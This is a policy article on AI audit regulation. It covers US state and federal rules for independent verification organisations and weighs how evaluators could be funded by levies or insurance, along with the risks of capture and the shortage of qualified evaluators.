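California's SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), but it doesn't require developers to hire them. To earn the designation, an organisation must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods" to the state's Government Operations Agency. Organisations that want to operate as IVOs must have the designation by 2028. Anthropic supported SB 813 in August, along with AB 1405, which doesn't require developers to buy audits either. OpenAI endorsed both on the day the governor signed them.

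Illinois made audits compulsory. According to Transformer, SB 315 has auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass. The audit would still catch a company that didn't do what it told the public it was doing, which outsiders often can't check now.

Other states are being more cautious. A Connecticut law passed in May 2026 set up a pilot in which the state can select up to five IVOs. This may be closer to independent assignment than the California system because the state makes the selection, though it could still let companies choose among the five. Virginia has asked a state commission to study whether IVOs would work. An Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence for organisations that can show they are independent of the AI industry.

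Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, a month after releasing their draft. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told one of the sponsors that the company supported the bill's IVO provision. OpenAI prefers federal requirements to separate state ones, but it could wait a long time for them. Transformer wrote in June that the draft was unlikely to get far, because House Democrats had signalled strong opposition and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical. The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, which might have stopped the Illinois audits before they began.

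President Trump called the one-page White House accord "morally binding", but the companies can ignore it without legal consequences. CNBC reported that it was still unclear how evaluators would be funded, how much access they would have and whom they would report to. A developer can keep its promise by hiring a firm it already knows to do a narrow task.

None of this has settled who should pay. In November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues were still asking how IVOs could be financially independent of the companies they examine without costing taxpayers too much.

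### Cost, capture and scarce expertise

A levy of 0.1% of revenue would take $1 from every $1,000, which a large company would barely notice. For a small developer, the rate matters less than whether it pays a levy or hires an auditor directly. Suppose an audit needs six people for a year, at $300,000 each including overheads, for a total of $1.8 million. A developer with $500 million in revenue would pay the full amount if it hired the auditor itself, but only $500,000 under the levy, with larger companies covering the rest. A small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large company's, which is a reason for large companies to share the cost, though they might call it unfair.

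Insurers could take on some of the cost. Brundage and colleagues argue that insurers have a strong reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which may benefit from this idea. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge less to developers that undergo credible testing, but they note that AI risks may be global, unlike car accidents. They also want clear liability laws, since a developer that doesn't expect to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to buy insurance.

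Insurance would work best for harms that happen often enough for insurers to learn from claims. Insurers also don't usually pay more than the policy limit. If the limit is $1 billion, an insurer has no direct financial reason to distinguish a $10 billion disaster from a $10 trillion one, although society has a very strong reason to do so. So insurers might pay for good tests of whether an AI agent leaks customers' data but still pay too little for tests of whether it could help start a pandemic.

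Pooling the money also creates a new dependence. If one levy body paid for all outside testing, an evaluator might get 100% of its income from that body, far above the 10% or 15% limit used elsewhere. That would be fine as long as the body wanted accurate reports, but if industry representatives or politicians gained control of it, evaluators would have no other funder. Some independent donor money would therefore be useful even under a good levy, because it could pay for work the body didn't want.

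Kalkar and colleagues worry about ideological capture as well as capture by industry. In ideological capture, evaluators choose which dangers to focus on according to their own beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria for which systems need an independent check, and IVOs to apply those criteria. This would stop IVOs from making policy, but it could also stop them from investigating a danger that no legislator had thought of. To address this, the law could let IVOs report problems outside their brief without giving them the power to order changes.

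More money won't immediately produce more qualified evaluators. At $300,000 per person, a $100 million levy would pay for about 333 people, and the field has only a few hundred. At first, salaries would probably rise faster than the amount of testing. Legislators could phase in the levy over several years and direct some of the early money to training new evaluators.

Licensing could help newcomers by making the requirements clear, or keep them out by demanding a long record of tests on unreleased models. Only existing evaluators have such a record, because developers decided whom to let in. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that evaluators are concentrated in well-resourced places and that the Global South is consistently underrepresented. If legislators required the experience that today's evaluators have, developers' past choices would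 continue to determine who could test them. A licensing body could avoid this by judging applicants on a trial task, such as finding faults that it had planted in a test model.
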